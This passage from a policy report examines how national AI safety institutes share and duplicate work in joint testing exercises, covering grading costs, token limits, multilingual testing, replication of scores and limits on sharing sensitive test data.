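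The larger saving was probably in skilled labour. In the third exercise, each language had 156 tasks for each of two agents, or 312 records to grade. If each record took ten minutes, one language would take 52 hours and all nine would take 468. A country that graded its own language got results for eight others in return, without having to find native speakers of Telugu and Farsi. Covering many languages has limited value by itself, though, because each result came from a single run of a small set of tasks.

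The exercises were mainly about methods. In the third, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes (*International Joint Testing Exercise*). That finding has dated quickly. Given AISI's later results with stronger models, a network that had fixed its limit at 2.5 million would now be underestimating new models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* sensibly recommends checking the limit on a comparable model before each set of tests.

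### What smaller institutes do and what they borrow

| Body | Its own work in the third exercise | What it borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the fraud and leak tests on its own software, Moonshot; wrote the grading guides | Public benchmarks; other members' language skills |
| Japan | Translated and graded Japanese; checked Singapore's English grades | Singapore's test runs |
| South Korea | Did the same for Korean; tested different model sizes and settings | Shared tasks and AI graders |
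| Canada | Translated and graded Farsi; helped to analyse the hacking runs | Singapore's test runs |
| EU AI Office | Ran hacking tests and analysed the records | Public benchmarks; American code for one of them |

Accounts of who led the exercises differ. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Japan as a joint leader of the second exercise, and the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a joint leader of the third. But Seah and colleagues say Singapore and the UK led the two halves of the third exercise.

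An institute can contribute without building a whole test, as South Korea did. It ran one of the shared models at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, with five repeats at each, and found that safety hardly changed. It then compared six open-weight models and found that the larger ones were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tests that the institutes couldn't explain.

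Canada's work shows the value of having people who know the language being tested. In some tests, agents seemed safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian researchers concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect the apparent safety to disappear as models improve. A tester who looked only at the scores could easily have thought a safeguard was working.

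Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models in any exercise, but the Farsi section of the report describes an extra Canadian test in which a safety filter with 2 billion parameters flagged every fraud prompt as harmful. A model that small would fit on one ordinary GPU, so even an institute with very little hardware can run some checks of its own.

India isn't a member of the network, and no Indian institute took part in the Hindi and Telugu tests. AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has tens of thousands of subsidised GPUs, but its language experts would have been more useful in these tests. Kenya is a member and contributed ten fraud tasks to the third exercise, but Singapore ran them.

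Adan and colleagues argue that this arrangement leaves countries like Kenya dependent on others, because contributing tasks doesn't let them repeat a test or decide how to score it. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. This is reasonable, and cheap for open-weight models. But the records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or preferred to spend their time on something else.

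Members also share software. The UK, EU and Australia used Inspect for their hacking tests, along with a version of one benchmark that the American centre had written, even though the United States didn't take part in the exercise. Sharing a cyber range, as the British and American institutes did with "The Last Ones", also saves design work. If a range cost $500,000 to design, five institutes could pay $100,000 each, but each would still need its own servers. More people would also know the attack path, and one leak would spoil the range for all five.

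### When duplication is worth paying for

The first joint exercise is the best evidence for doing some tests twice. On the same mathematics questions, Llama scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the US's. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the three teams compared their code and records and traced the differences to token limits and to how their software extracted the model's answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. If Singapore had tested alone and shared the result, every member would have had the wrong figure.

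On the reading test, the US team measured a score of 82.7, the Singapore team 77.5 and the UK team 73.3. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions, but no team had made a mistake. If the network had required further tests for any model that scored at least 80, only the US result would have triggered them.

Replicating a test can cost much less than running it the first time. In the earlier $200,000 example, a second institute could make one attempt instead of ten at each task with each version. That would cost $20,000 and give a margin of error of a little over 2 percentage points if all the attempts were independent. The true margin would be wider, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, but the replication would probably still detect an error as large as Singapore's.

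The second institute should write its own scoring code, since two teams with the same software will repeat each other's mistakes. Mistakes in a shared benchmark can also affect both teams. One hacking task in the third exercise gave the wrong file name, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Staff found the fault by reading the records, and running the task in three more countries wouldn't have fixed it.

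Even work with many participants may not be checked carefully. The third report's detailed analysis identifies model E as less successful at higher temperature, but its summary of key findings identifies model F instead.

### What institutes can't share

Some duplication is unavoidable. An American official can't give classified nuclear questions to nine other governments, and an institute's agreement with a developer may not let it share access or results with another institute. Canada's institute has argued for being open about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets.

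National interests can also limit co-operation. The American centre, then called CAISI, said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as good measurement (CAISI, 2026). A country that relied entirely on the centre's findings would have received no new ones once it stopped publishing them.

Institutes can share more of their preparation than their most sensitive tests. NAAIMES (2026), the network's first joint guidance, covers how to choose tests and draw out a model's full ability, and any evaluator can use it without seeing secret questions. For open-weight models, institutes can also exchange code, records and scores. For closed models, two institutes that each have access could run their own secret questions and compare conclusions. If they disagreed about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer would have good reason to delay the release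 while the institutes found out why.
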